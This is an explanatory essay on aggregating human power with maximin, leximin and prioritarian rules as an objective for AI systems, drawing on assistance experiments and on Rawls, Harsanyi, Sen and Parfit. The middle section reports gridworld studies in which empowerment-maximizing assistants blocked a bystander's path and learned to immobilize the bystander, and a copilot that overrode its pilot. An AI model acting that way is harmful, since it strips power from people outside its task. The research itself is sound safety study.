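# Maximin and Leximin Aggregation of Human Power under Advanced AI

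## What does it mean to maximize the power of the least powerful person?

Maximin and leximin are rules for ranking outcomes that affect more than one person. Maximin ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Leximin does the same, but breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Both rules come from welfare economics and political philosophy, where John Rawls's theory of justice made the idea behind them famous. Economists usually apply them to income or wellbeing. Here they apply to human power, meaning how wide a range of goals a person could attain. Some AI researchers want to build systems whose objective is to protect or increase that power. A system that does this for more than one person needs a rule for how much each person's power counts.

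### Why power, and not people's goals

Much research on assistive AI has the system watch a person's behavior, infer the goal behind it and act on that inference. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) explain why the inference is hard. People often act in ways that don't serve their stated goals, and sometimes they don't know their goals or change their minds. A system that optimizes hard for a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. As an alternative, they offer the analogy of a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter without deciding in advance what the child's best life would be.

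Du, Tiomkin and colleagues had already built agents on this principle in *AvE* (2020). Their agents have no information about the human's goal, so they remove obstacles and leave the human to pursue it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

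A small simulation shows what such an objective can produce. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put a simulated robot and a simulated human into a grid of cells, with a locked door between the human and part of the grid. The robot's reward depended only on the human's power, and every open cell counted as a place the human might want to reach. Nobody told the robot which cell the human was actually after. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way. (There was only one human in the grid, so the experiment could not test how to weigh one person's power against another's.)

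The other motive is safety. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over economic and cultural work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, describes an early stage of this scenario. Teams of humans and AI assistants may outcompete humans who work alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Important work could then drift away from those values before any fully autonomous AI competes with people. An AI system with human power as its objective would counteract that drift, provided it measures power well.

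### Counting power in bits

Individual human power measures, in bits, how wide a range of goals a person could attain. A person who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, so a free choice between two goals is one bit.

A prisoner whose day runs the same way whatever he does has one possible outcome, which is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Someone with two job offers, who is sure of getting whichever she accepts, has 1 bit, and someone with eight certain options has 3 bits. Each doubling adds one bit, so an extra option counts for more when a person has few. Going from one option to two adds as much as going from 512 to 1,024. The bits from independent choices add together. A person who can pick any of four apartments (2 bits) and any of eight jobs (3 bits), in any combination, has 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits.

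Real options are rarely certain, so Heitzig and Potham use probabilities in the 2025 paper. For each goal the person might have, the AI system estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a small discount for delay. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), adds the results over all the goals, and takes the logarithm of the sum.

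Suppose someone must choose between two coin tosses with four different possible prizes. The person can get each prize with probability ½ by picking the right coin. Each prize therefore contributes (½)² = ¼, so the total is 1 and the person has 0 bits of power. A choice between two certain prizes gives 1 bit. The exponent makes reliable options count for more than gambles.

The phrase "if they pursued it" also matters, because the estimate relies on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Having more options therefore doesn't always give a person more power. If β measures how reliably a person picks what serves their goal, and ζ is the exponent, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. Beyond that number, extra options confuse the person more than they help.

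Any rule that gives priority to the lowest value depends on how low the scale can go. In the 2025 version, power could be negative, and a person facing a single coin toss they could not influence scored −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, require the list of possible goals to cover every state the world could be in. The present state therefore always fulfils at least one goal, so nobody's power can fall below 0.

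Klyubin and colleagues introduced an older measure, empowerment, in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses, or roughly how much the agent's actions can determine later states of the world. A person with a hundred possible actions that all have the same effect has zero empowerment, but if one of those actions has a different effect, the person has 1 bit, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates.

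Empowerment leaves goals out entirely, and the two measures can disagree badly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with a person who might hold any of four goals, and an AI system that can arrange the person's surroundings in one of two ways for three time steps:

- The person can flip any of seven switches, none of which has any bearing on the four goals, and can make no progress toward any of them. There are eight possible moves at each step (one of the switches, or nothing), so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
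- The switches do nothing, and the person can attain whichever of the four goals they hold, for certain. Empowerment is only about 3.7 bits.

An AI system that maximizes empowerment would choose the useless switches. Individual human power is higher in the second arrangement, at log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This is a good reason to use it to identify who has the least power, although many experiments on assistance have used empowerment or an approximation of it. It does not justify relying on either measure to guide a powerful system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the quantities they compare is a safe objective by itself, and Heitzig and Potham ask for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make the whole approach fail.

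### From one person to several

Power has to be aggregated when an AI system affects more than one person, because increasing one person's power can reduce another's even if nobody intends it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, so the manager gains flexibility and the rest of the team loses it. The other team members are bystanders, people whom the assistant affects while it works for someone else. They suffer disempowerment, a fall in power compared with a stated reference case, such as an assistant that acts at random. One could describe the assistant as giving the manager's power a weight of one and everybody else's a weight of zero. Few people would defend that weighting for a system that affects the whole team, but any replacement must also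 combine the team's powers in some way.

An aggregation rule turns a list of individual powers into a ranking of outcomes. The sum ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's power. Maximin ranks them only by the lowest individual power in each, with higher being better. Leximin sorts each outcome's list from lowest to highest and compares the sorted lists place by place. The outcome with more power at the first difference ranks higher. An AI objective that applies maximin or leximin to human power is a worst-off-first objective.

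Suppose an AI system can follow one of three policies, and three people end up with the following powers, in bits.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 1 | 1, 6, 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

Maximizing the sum favors A by a wide margin. Measured in certain options, A leaves Ana with 2, Ben with 64 and Chloe with 512, while B leaves each of them with 4.

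Maximin rejects A because Ana has only 1 bit of power. It ranks B and C equally because the lowest power in both is 2 bits. Leximin picks C because the sorted lists match in the first two places, and in the third C has 3 bits while B has 2. The leximin ranking does not depend on who holds the power, so C would rank the same if Ana had received the extra bit instead of Ben.

Maximin's tie between B and C looks like a mistake, because C gives Ben more power and leaves nobody with less. In a more extreme case, maximin also ties an outcome where all three people have 0 bits with one where Ana has 0 and Ben and Chloe have 9 each. Leximin breaks these ties, which is why theorists tend to prefer it. But it differs from maximin only when there is an exact tie, and an AI system that estimates power to several decimal places will rarely find one. If Ana has 2.000 bits under one policy and 2.001 under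 another, leximin picks the second without comparing Ben's and Chloe's power, just as maximin does.

### The appeal of the rule, and two worries

Worst-off-first rules appeal to people who worry about AI and power mainly because the sum lets other people's gains outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. The sum ranks A above C because Ben and Chloe together gain 10 bits and Ana loses only 1. It would still rank A higher if Ana's loss took away her last choice. Under maximin or leximin, no gain to others can justify pushing someone below the level that would otherwise be the lowest. These rules don't give better-off people the same protection. Moving from A to C cuts Chloe's options from 512 to 4, and both rules rank C above A.

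A powerless person is also easy to miss in a total, especially in a large population. Suppose a million people have 8 bits each. If one of them falls to 0, the total drops by only one part in a million. If each of the others also gains a hundred-thousandth of a bit, the total rises, and a system that tracked only the total would record an improvement. The lowest value, by contrast, falls from 8 to 0. For anyone who fears that people will lose influence one at a time, or one small group at a time, this sensitivity to individual losses is probably the stronger of the two attractions.

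The worries come from the same feature, because if the lowest value decides which policy is chosen, one person's situation can determine what happens to everyone else. Suppose the least powerful of those million people has 2 bits and the rest have 9, and some policy would put everyone at 2.1 bits. Maximin and leximin both favor the policy, although it would raise one person from 4 options to about 4.3 and reduce the other 999,999 people from 512 options to about 4.3.

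Gains to everyone else do not matter under maximin if the lowest value stays the same, and under leximin they matter only as tie-breakers. An AI system with a strict worst-off-first objective might therefore reject a policy that greatly benefits almost everybody and leaves the least powerful person no worse off, if another policy would give that person slightly more power.

The main current proposal, which Heitzig and Potham put forward in 2025 and reworked in August 2026, uses a soft minimum instead of strict maximin. A soft minimum is a smooth function of everyone's power in which the lowest values dominate but the others still count. With the setting they chose in 2025, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit of power can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options, but gains to two others can. For example, if three people have 1 bit each, a policy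 that takes one of them to 0 and lifts the other two above 2 bits is an improvement under the soft minimum, but not under strict maximin.

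## What happens when an AI empowers one person and ignores the rest?

Most experiments with AI systems that try to empower people involve one assistant and one person. These experiments have mostly gone well, but they don't show how the assistant affects other people nearby.

### One person, one assistant

In its early experiments, *AvE* compared two versions of an assistant in a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells. Heavy blocks that only the assistant could move hemmed in a simulated human. One version guessed the human's goal from the human's movements, and the other increased the number of distinct positions in which the human and the blocks could end up. With the human trapped in the center and every cell a possible goal, the guessing assistant succeeded in 50% of trials and the empowering one in 100%. When the guessing assistant failed, it had guessed wrong and parked a block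 on the real goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so nothing changed. Guessing worked better when there were only two candidate goals and one of them was right. It then succeeded every time and took about half as many steps.

Du and colleagues then had 20 volunteers land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Adding a rough stand-in for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The stand-in was the spread of final positions across ten random simulated flights. When the stand-in had too much weight in the reward, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps the pilot's options open but prevents landing.

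The strongest evidence from real users comes from the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method uses a language model's estimate of how predictable the code is to find where the assistant should stop and leave a decision to the programmer. During training, the assistant sees a half-finished program and learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by the language model, stays above a cutoff. The cutoff was about 1 in 16 in the version they tested on people.

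Eighteen people tried this assistant and a comparison assistant on a programming problem, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant used the same model without the special training and was limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the empowering assistant (p = 0.015), and its suggestions had a 31% higher acceptance rate.

That 31% is a relative difference. Ellis and colleagues report that participants accepted 8.08% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. The empowering assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for the empowering assistant and 21 for the other. People seem to have liked the empowering assistant because it interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. They deleted about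 10 characters per accepted suggestion, against 13 with the other assistant. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant.

Each participant worked alone on a self-contained puzzle, so there was nobody else whose power the assistant could reduce.

### Adding a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised the problem in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. They had caregiving in mind, where a robot that helps a frail person at home shares that home with relatives and caregivers. They followed the abstract with a full paper in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. To study the problem, they built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid.

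Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward only for reaching their own goal, and the assistant doesn't know either goal. Yang and colleagues first trained the two simulated humans alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then froze the humans' behavior and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, or one of several similar quantities that also don't depend on goals. They estimated a person's empowerment by calculating how much that person's actions, if chosen at random, would reveal about where the person ends up.

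The reference case for judging disempowerment is a policy π₀, such as doing nothing or acting at random. If *E*_B is the bystander's empowerment, an assistant with policy π disempowers the bystander when

expected *E*_B under π < expected *E*_B under π₀.

This definition doesn't require any conflict between the two people's goals. In the first example grid, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway, and it never pulls the box back. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant's objective gives it no reason to prefer this harmless option, because the bystander's empowerment has a weight of zero.

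Yang and colleagues also prove a more general result: disempowerment emerges when an assistant systematically selects actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. Some bookkeeping shows how such local trade-offs add up. Let *V*ₜ(*s*) be the empowerment the bystander can expect at the end of an episode if the reference policy controls the assistant from state *s* at time *t* onward. Let *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the same expectation if the assistant takes action *a* first and the reference policy takes over afterward. The difference *Q*ₜ − *V*ₜ is what that one action adds to the bystander's prospects, or takes away from them. Over an episode of *T* steps,

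expected final *E*_B under π − expected final *E*_B under π₀ = Σₜ 𝔼_π[*Q*ₜ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − *V*ₜ(*sₜ*)],

where the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1 and 𝔼_π is the average over the states and actions that π produces. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total loss is just the sum of the average losses at each step. Twenty actions that each cost the bystander a tenth of a bit take away 2 bits, although none of them would look alarming in isolation. An occasional costly action need not matter, because a later one can make up for it (the assistant could clear the hallway again). The trouble comes when the actions that help the user most also tend to be the ones that cost the bystander something.

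### How often it happens

The 2026 revision reports disempowerment in 27–96% of environments that a program generated by varying the layout. The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective and what it could do, not only on the layout. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a narrower range, 27–56%, for an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment.

The first version of the paper shows in more detail how the assistant's abilities matter. Yang and colleagues tried four sets of abilities, each in its own example grid, and found significant disempowerment in all four:

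- **Pushing and pulling nearby boxes.** The assistant blocked the hallway, as described above.
- **Only pushing nearby boxes.** The assistant helped the user less, but the bystander lost about as much as before. Limiting what the assistant could do therefore reduced the benefit without reducing the harm.
- **Moving any box from anywhere.** The assistant had no body, so it could not get in anyone's way itself. It still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes.
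- **Moving any box and freezing the bystander.** The assistant could immobilize the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do so, and did it more often as training went on.

The freezing result is probably the most worrying. The objective didn't reward harming the bystander, but the assistant froze the bystander more as the user's empowerment rose. It apparently learned that a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

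Yang and colleagues also generated 110 variations of the push-and-pull grid by moving the key and the goals. In 106 of them (96%), training the assistant raised the user's empowerment and lowered the bystander's. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box in. All 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are versions of one bad situation, and the 96% is weak evidence of how often such situations arise. The effect also depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time, and Yang and colleagues designed the grids to have one.

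Many real settings have bottlenecks, such as a shared calendar or a limited budget, but little is known about whether assistants disempower bystanders in them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude, but it looked for harm to the users. A similar study of the people around those users would be more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, since small losses to bystanders would be easy to miss in the users' own conversations.

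### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to give the bystander some weight, so Yang and colleagues first retrained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They had expected this not to solve the problem, but it mostly did. Across the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. (The paper's appendix lists 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would be 48%.) Where the bystander gained, its empowerment was only about 2% higher than with an assistant that acted at random.

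Compared with an assistant that served only the user, the summed objective significantly reduced both the user's gain in empowerment and the user's reward, while the bystander's reward rose. Yang and colleagues therefore question whether the sum is a good objective for an assistant meant to help one particular person. Someone who thinks the assistant also owes something to bystanders could see the same result as a fair tradeoff, especially since in the original grid both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues also point out that the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

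### What a minimum would change

Maximizing the minimum power instead of the sum would sometimes change the assistant's choice, but the new choice would not always be better for the bystander. Suppose the assistant has four options in a grid like these, with the following invented results in bits of power.

| Assistant's action | User | Bystander | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
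| Block the hallway | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Partly obstruct the hallway | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Step aside | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

An assistant that serves only the user blocks the hallway. An assistant that maximizes the sum of their power also blocks it, because the user gains 5 bits and the bystander loses only 3. Under maximin or leximin, the assistant obstructs the hallway only partially, which leaves everyone with at least 3 bits.

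But the partial obstruction still disempowers the bystander, who would have had 5 bits if the assistant had waited. Only stepping aside helps the user without reducing the bystander's power, and an assistant maximizing either the sum or the minimum would not choose it. Worst-off-first rules protect whoever has the least power, and in these grids that is often the user, who starts out trapped. Maximizing the minimum could therefore reduce the bystander's power more than maximizing the sum would, as long as the bystander still had more power than the user. If the aim is that nobody should lose power because of someone else's assistant, a constraint against reducing any bystander's power below the reference case would fit better.

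In the original grid, where stepping aside helps the user just as much as blocking the hallway, a weighted sum prevents the harm if it gives the bystander any positive weight. Strict maximin might not prevent it. If the user remained the less powerful of the two either way, the lowest value would be the same for both actions, and maximin would rank them equally. Leximin would break the tie in the bystander's favor.

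Yang and colleagues do not appear to have tested a minimum in either version of the paper. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot using their soft minimum would be even more reluctant to give a person the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. They do not analyze this hypothesis formally, and they leave experiments to a later paper.

The existing results support counting bystanders at all more strongly than they support putting the least powerful person first. In a grid with two people, a plain sum already removed most of the measured harm, but that setup can't test how a sum treats one powerless person in a large population.

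## Why might power be owed to the worst-off first?

Whether the least powerful person has a stronger claim to help than anybody else is a moral question that no gridworld experiment can settle. Philosophers have long argued about versions of it. Heitzig and Potham point out that consequentialists, believers in moral duties and virtue ethicists can all defend a duty to empower people who have little power. A duty to help those people first is a stronger claim, and the best-known argument for it comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who published it in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 and spent much of the next three decades correcting it.

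### Rawls's two principles

Rawls was looking for principles to govern the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. The late version by Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, comes to this:

1. Everyone has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, the right to vote and the protections of the rule of law.
2. Social and economic inequalities must go with positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The requirement about the least advantaged is the difference principle.

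Equal liberties take priority over fair opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. A government therefore may not take the vote away from a group that would use it to block economic growth, even if the growth would make that group richer.

Rawls also needed a way to tell who is least advantaged. He did not want to compare people's happiness, or how far they had satisfied their preferences, because citizens disagree about what makes a life good. He compared their shares of primary goods instead, which are things people need whatever their plans. There are five kinds:

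- basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a real range of opportunities
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that all citizens have equal rights

This is close to the reason for building an AI system around people's power and not their goals.

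### Which kinds of power the difference principle covers

Powers of office are on the list, but it is only partly right to say that Rawls would have maximized the lowest individual power.

Rawls's idea of the worth of a liberty is the part of his theory that best fits human power. Two people can have the same right to travel, but it is worth more to the one who can afford a ticket, who also has more individual human power. Rawls held that the difference principle maximizes how much the liberties everyone shares are worth to the least advantaged. The principle also covers authority at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists powers and prerogatives, along with income and wealth, among the things that may be unequal if the inequality does the most for those at the bottom. A hospital could give surgeons authority over nurses on these grounds.

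Rawls held political power to a different standard. He required the political liberties to have "fair value", so that people have roughly the same chance of holding office and influencing elections however rich or poor they are. An arrangement that gave a few people most of the political influence would fail this test even if it left the poorest with slightly more influence than any other arrangement. Rawls argued that the political arena has limited space, so people with greater means can band together and exclude the others. He doubted that the difference principle could prevent this.

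An AI system that measured everything in bits would miss the distinction between political rights and other options. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so it adds almost nothing to the probability that the voter attains a goal. Suppose the least powerful person in a country has eight guaranteed options and a vote. An AI system could take away the vote, add a ninth option and raise that person's power from 3 bits to about 3.17. Leximin would rank this as an improvement, but Rawls would forbid it. A worst-off-first objective based on Rawls therefore has to include equal political rights as a constraint and apply leximin only within it.

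Rawls also used the difference principle to compare whole systems of public rules, and his least advantaged are a group, the income class with the lowest expectations over a whole life. An AI assistant choosing whose request to handle first makes a much smaller decision. But a single system that served millions of people, under published rules they could plan around, would look much more like an institution. Rawls's argument applies with more force to such a system than to a household robot.

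### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment, the original position. Representatives of the citizens must agree on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not the class, talents, race, sex or religion of the people they represent. They therefore cannot tailor the principles to favor those people, so Rawls held that whatever principles they would agree on are fair.

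One way for them to choose is to look at the worst outcome each option could lead to, and take the option whose worst outcome is best. This is maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. Rawls thought it made sense only under special conditions:

- The choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- The outcome they can guarantee is already quite satisfactory, so they have little to gain by aiming higher.
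- The other options could turn out far worse, perhaps intolerably so.

Rawls thought the conditions for using maximin held well enough when the alternative to his two principles was maximizing average utility. His principles guarantee everyone the basic liberties and adequate means to use them. A society that maximized average utility might restrict a small minority's religion if enough other people benefited. A representative who risked this would be gambling with something believers do not regard as negotiable. The agreement is also permanent, and people should not promise to live by terms they might find unbearable.

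The argument most people associate with Rawls, that people choosing principles under uncertainty should choose by the worst outcome, gives worst-off-first rules much less support than one might expect. It supports his two principles as a package, and above all the liberties. To test the difference principle separately, Rawls compared the package with a rival that had the same liberties and fair opportunities but maximized average utility above a social minimum. Because that minimum already protects people from intolerable outcomes, the case for choosing by the worst outcome no longer applies. Rawls said outright that his argument for the difference principle over such rivals does not rely on that rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he had already insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices were "two very different things".

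The conditions can fail badly for power too. In the earlier example of a million people, one policy leaves the worst-off person with 2 bits and the other gives everyone 2.1. A guarantee of 2.1 bits is hardly satisfactory, and 2 bits is not disastrously lower. Someone could therefore accept everything Rawls says about uncertainty and still reject the second policy.

Rawls's case for the difference principle rests mostly on reciprocity. In an example with invented numbers, two groups produce goods together, and their shares of primary goods depend on how strongly the economy rewards scarce skills.

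| Arrangement | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate incentives | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Strong incentives | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Moving from equal shares to moderate incentives benefits both groups. Moving from moderate to strong incentives benefits the more advantaged but makes the others worse off. The difference principle selects moderate incentives, even though the sum is higher with strong ones. Rawls thought that people with less can willingly accept an inequality that also benefits them. It is much harder to ask them to accept even less, for life, so that people who already have more can gain. The more advantaged also owe part of their position to talents and family backgrounds that they did nothing to deserve.

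Rawls admitted that this second comparison was less decisive than the first. It also assumes that the people dividing the benefits cooperated to produce them. He treated distributing goods among people who had no part in making them as a different problem, which his theory was not meant to address. If AI systems did most of the production, dividing the resulting power could be more like that problem, and reciprocity would be a weaker reason to favor the worst-off. The point about luck would be less affected, because being born in the right country or owning the right shares is no more deserved than talent.

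### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued against choosing by the worst outcome. In his example, you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can only take up by flying. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much better the job.

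Harsanyi's rational chooser maximizes expected utility instead. Behind the veil, this person assumes an equal chance of being any of the *n* people in the society. Expected utility is then the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so the chooser picks the society with the highest average utility. In Harsanyi's view, anyone who chooses by the worst position acts as though they were almost certain to end up in it.

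He argued that people who decline to use probabilities still act as if they had assigned them. If someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, then whichever bet you take, you act as if you had a view about whether the candidate's chances are above or below one half.

Harsanyi's position and maximin can favor the same distribution of power, even when another has a much higher average. Suppose that in society X nine people have 8 bits of power each and one has 2, while in society Y all ten have 3. Maximin favors Y, although average power is 7.4 bits in X and only 3 in Y. Harsanyi averages utility, which reflects how much things matter to people and need not rise in proportion to bits. If utility is 0 at 2 bits, 10 at 3 bits and 11 at 8 bits, the average is 9.9 in X and 10 in Y, so Harsanyi's chooser also picks Y. Much of the practical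 disagreement between the two positions therefore depends on how bad it is to be at the bottom.

Rawls agreed that using maximin for every risky choice, including everyday ones, would be irrational, and he had never proposed it. But he denied that the people behind the veil could have well-founded probabilities, since they know nothing about their society's culture or history. He also considered a utility curve much like the one above, with a sharp bend at the level his principles guarantee. A utilitarian with that curve could arrive at his principles. Rawls welcomed this agreement, but he thought such a curve only expressed, in mathematical form, a moral judgment about which interests of free and equal citizens come first.

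Harsanyi also described cases where a tiny benefit to the worst-off person imposes large losses on others. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this baffling and asked how many people must be involved before the principles of morality change. The same difficulty arises if the doctor's choice is turned into a question about a national health budget. Harsanyi was right that numbers alone can't make the difference. Rawls's later distinction between designing a fair system of cooperation and dividing up a stock of goods is a better reply, though it is not obvious which of these describes setting a health budget.

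Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because they built different assumptions into the veil of ignorance, not because of a technical dispute about decision theory. Rawls built in autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi built in an impersonal point of view that adds up everyone's utility. This seems correct, and it means that an AI designer cannot choose a rule by appealing to the veil. The designer first has to decide whether it is acceptable to treat a population like one person facing a lottery, where gains in some outcomes can make up for losses in others.

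### Capabilities and rights

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that we should compare people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than their primary goods. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than other people to get around, so people with equal incomes can have very unequal lives. (Rawls had assumed, as a simplification, that everyone's abilities are within the range needed for normal cooperation.) The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed Sen's idea into a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment.

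Heitzig and Potham based their measure of individual human power partly on this tradition, and their measure has the same advantage over primary goods. If a building has no ramp, a person who needs one can attain fewer goals, so their power is lower whatever their income.

Sen and Nussbaum also care about which things a person can do, which a count of attainable goals does not measure. If the list of possible goals includes breakfast cereals, a choice of eight cereals is worth 3 bits, the same as a choice of eight careers. Heitzig and Potham accept treating such choices alike because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to draw up, and an AI system would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it. The capability approach also does not lead to leximin by itself. Nussbaum asks for every person to reach a threshold in each central capability, and Sen left open how to weigh one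 person's capabilities against another's. The approach therefore gives much weaker support for ranking outcomes by the lowest total than for caring about what people can attain.

Another argument starts from individual rights. In the 1990s, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura modeled a right as a person's freedom to choose among certain actions, and argued that a society can value such rights apart from the outcomes they lead to. A very modest version gives each person the final say over at least one private matter, such as which religion to practice. If the person has two options, and either is sure to take effect if chosen, this amounts to 1 bit of power. An AI system would then have a strong reason not to let anyone fall to 0 bits, but no particular reason to raise the lowest person from 5 bits to 6 by reducing everyone else's power. Like Nussbaum's thresholds, this argument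 supports a guaranteed minimum.

### Levelling down, and priority without ranks

Some people favor the worst-off because they think inequality is bad in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a well-known problem for this view in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* The view implies that bringing everyone down to the level of the worst-off makes things better in at least one respect, even though it helps nobody. Parfit's example was blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind, and many people find it hard to see anything good in that.

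Leximin avoids the problem. Suppose three people have 2, 6 and 9 bits of power, and a policy would leave all three with 2. The lowest value stays at 2, but the second-lowest falls from 6 to 2, so leximin ranks the policy's outcome as worse. The same is true whenever some people lose power and nobody gains any, because at least one value in the sorted list must fall and none can rise.

Plain maximin is less safe because it ranks the two outcomes equally, so an AI system that used it would have no reason to avoid the pointless loss. As Shenoy and Martin note, Rawls had already included the tie-breaking version in *A Theory of Justice*.

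Parfit himself suggested the priority view, now usually called prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It differs from leximin in two ways. The extra weight is finite, so large enough gains to other people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off. The weight also depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms. If the least powerful person alive had 20 bits, or about a million certain options, leximin would still give that person strict priority over everyone with 21. A prioritarian could reasonably think that none of them had a strong claim to more power.

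Two policies from the introduction illustrate the first difference. Policy A gives Ana 2 certain options, Ben 64 and Chloe 512, and policy C gives them 4, 8 and 4. Suppose each person with *k* certain options adds a penalty of 1/*k*, and the best policy is the one with the smallest total penalty. This rule is prioritarian, because going from 2 options to 4 reduces the penalty far more than going from 256 to 512.

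- A: 1/2 + 1/64 + 1/512 ≈ 0.52
- C: 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 ≈ 0.63

So A wins, although it leaves Ana with only two options. With a penalty of 1/*k*², the totals are about 0.25 for A and 0.14 for C, so C wins, as it does under leximin. Prioritarianism is a family of rules, some close to a plain sum and others close to leximin. The soft minimum that Heitzig and Potham propose belongs to this family, and their inequality-aversion parameter ξ is the exponent on *k*.

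### When someone else is far stronger

All the rules so far are based on how much power each person has, and use the gaps between people only to decide who comes first. Suppose a policy raises Ana from 2 bits to 3 and Ben from 6 bits to 20. Leximin and any prioritarian rule would rank this as an improvement. Ana may disagree if she lives next to Ben and he can now do almost anything he likes.

Measurements of power should already reflect part of her worry. If Ben will use his new power to take away Ana's options, Ana's power will fall, and an AI system that forecasts well will count the loss. But the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican idea of freedom in the 1990s, argues that counting such losses is not enough. On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A slave whose kind master lets him do as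 he pleases most days is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill.

Individual human power, as Heitzig and Potham measure it, falls only slightly when a person lives at another's mercy. They calculate a person's chances of success by averaging over the goals that other people might have. Suppose Ana has eight options that would be certain if Ben left her alone, but Ben could block all of them and would do so under one in twenty of the goals he might hold. Each option then has a 95% chance of success. With their suggested exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, Ana's power is log₂(8 × 0.95²), or about 2.85 bits. That is only 0.15 bits less than if Ben could not interfere, although Pettit would say that she needs Ben's permission for everything.

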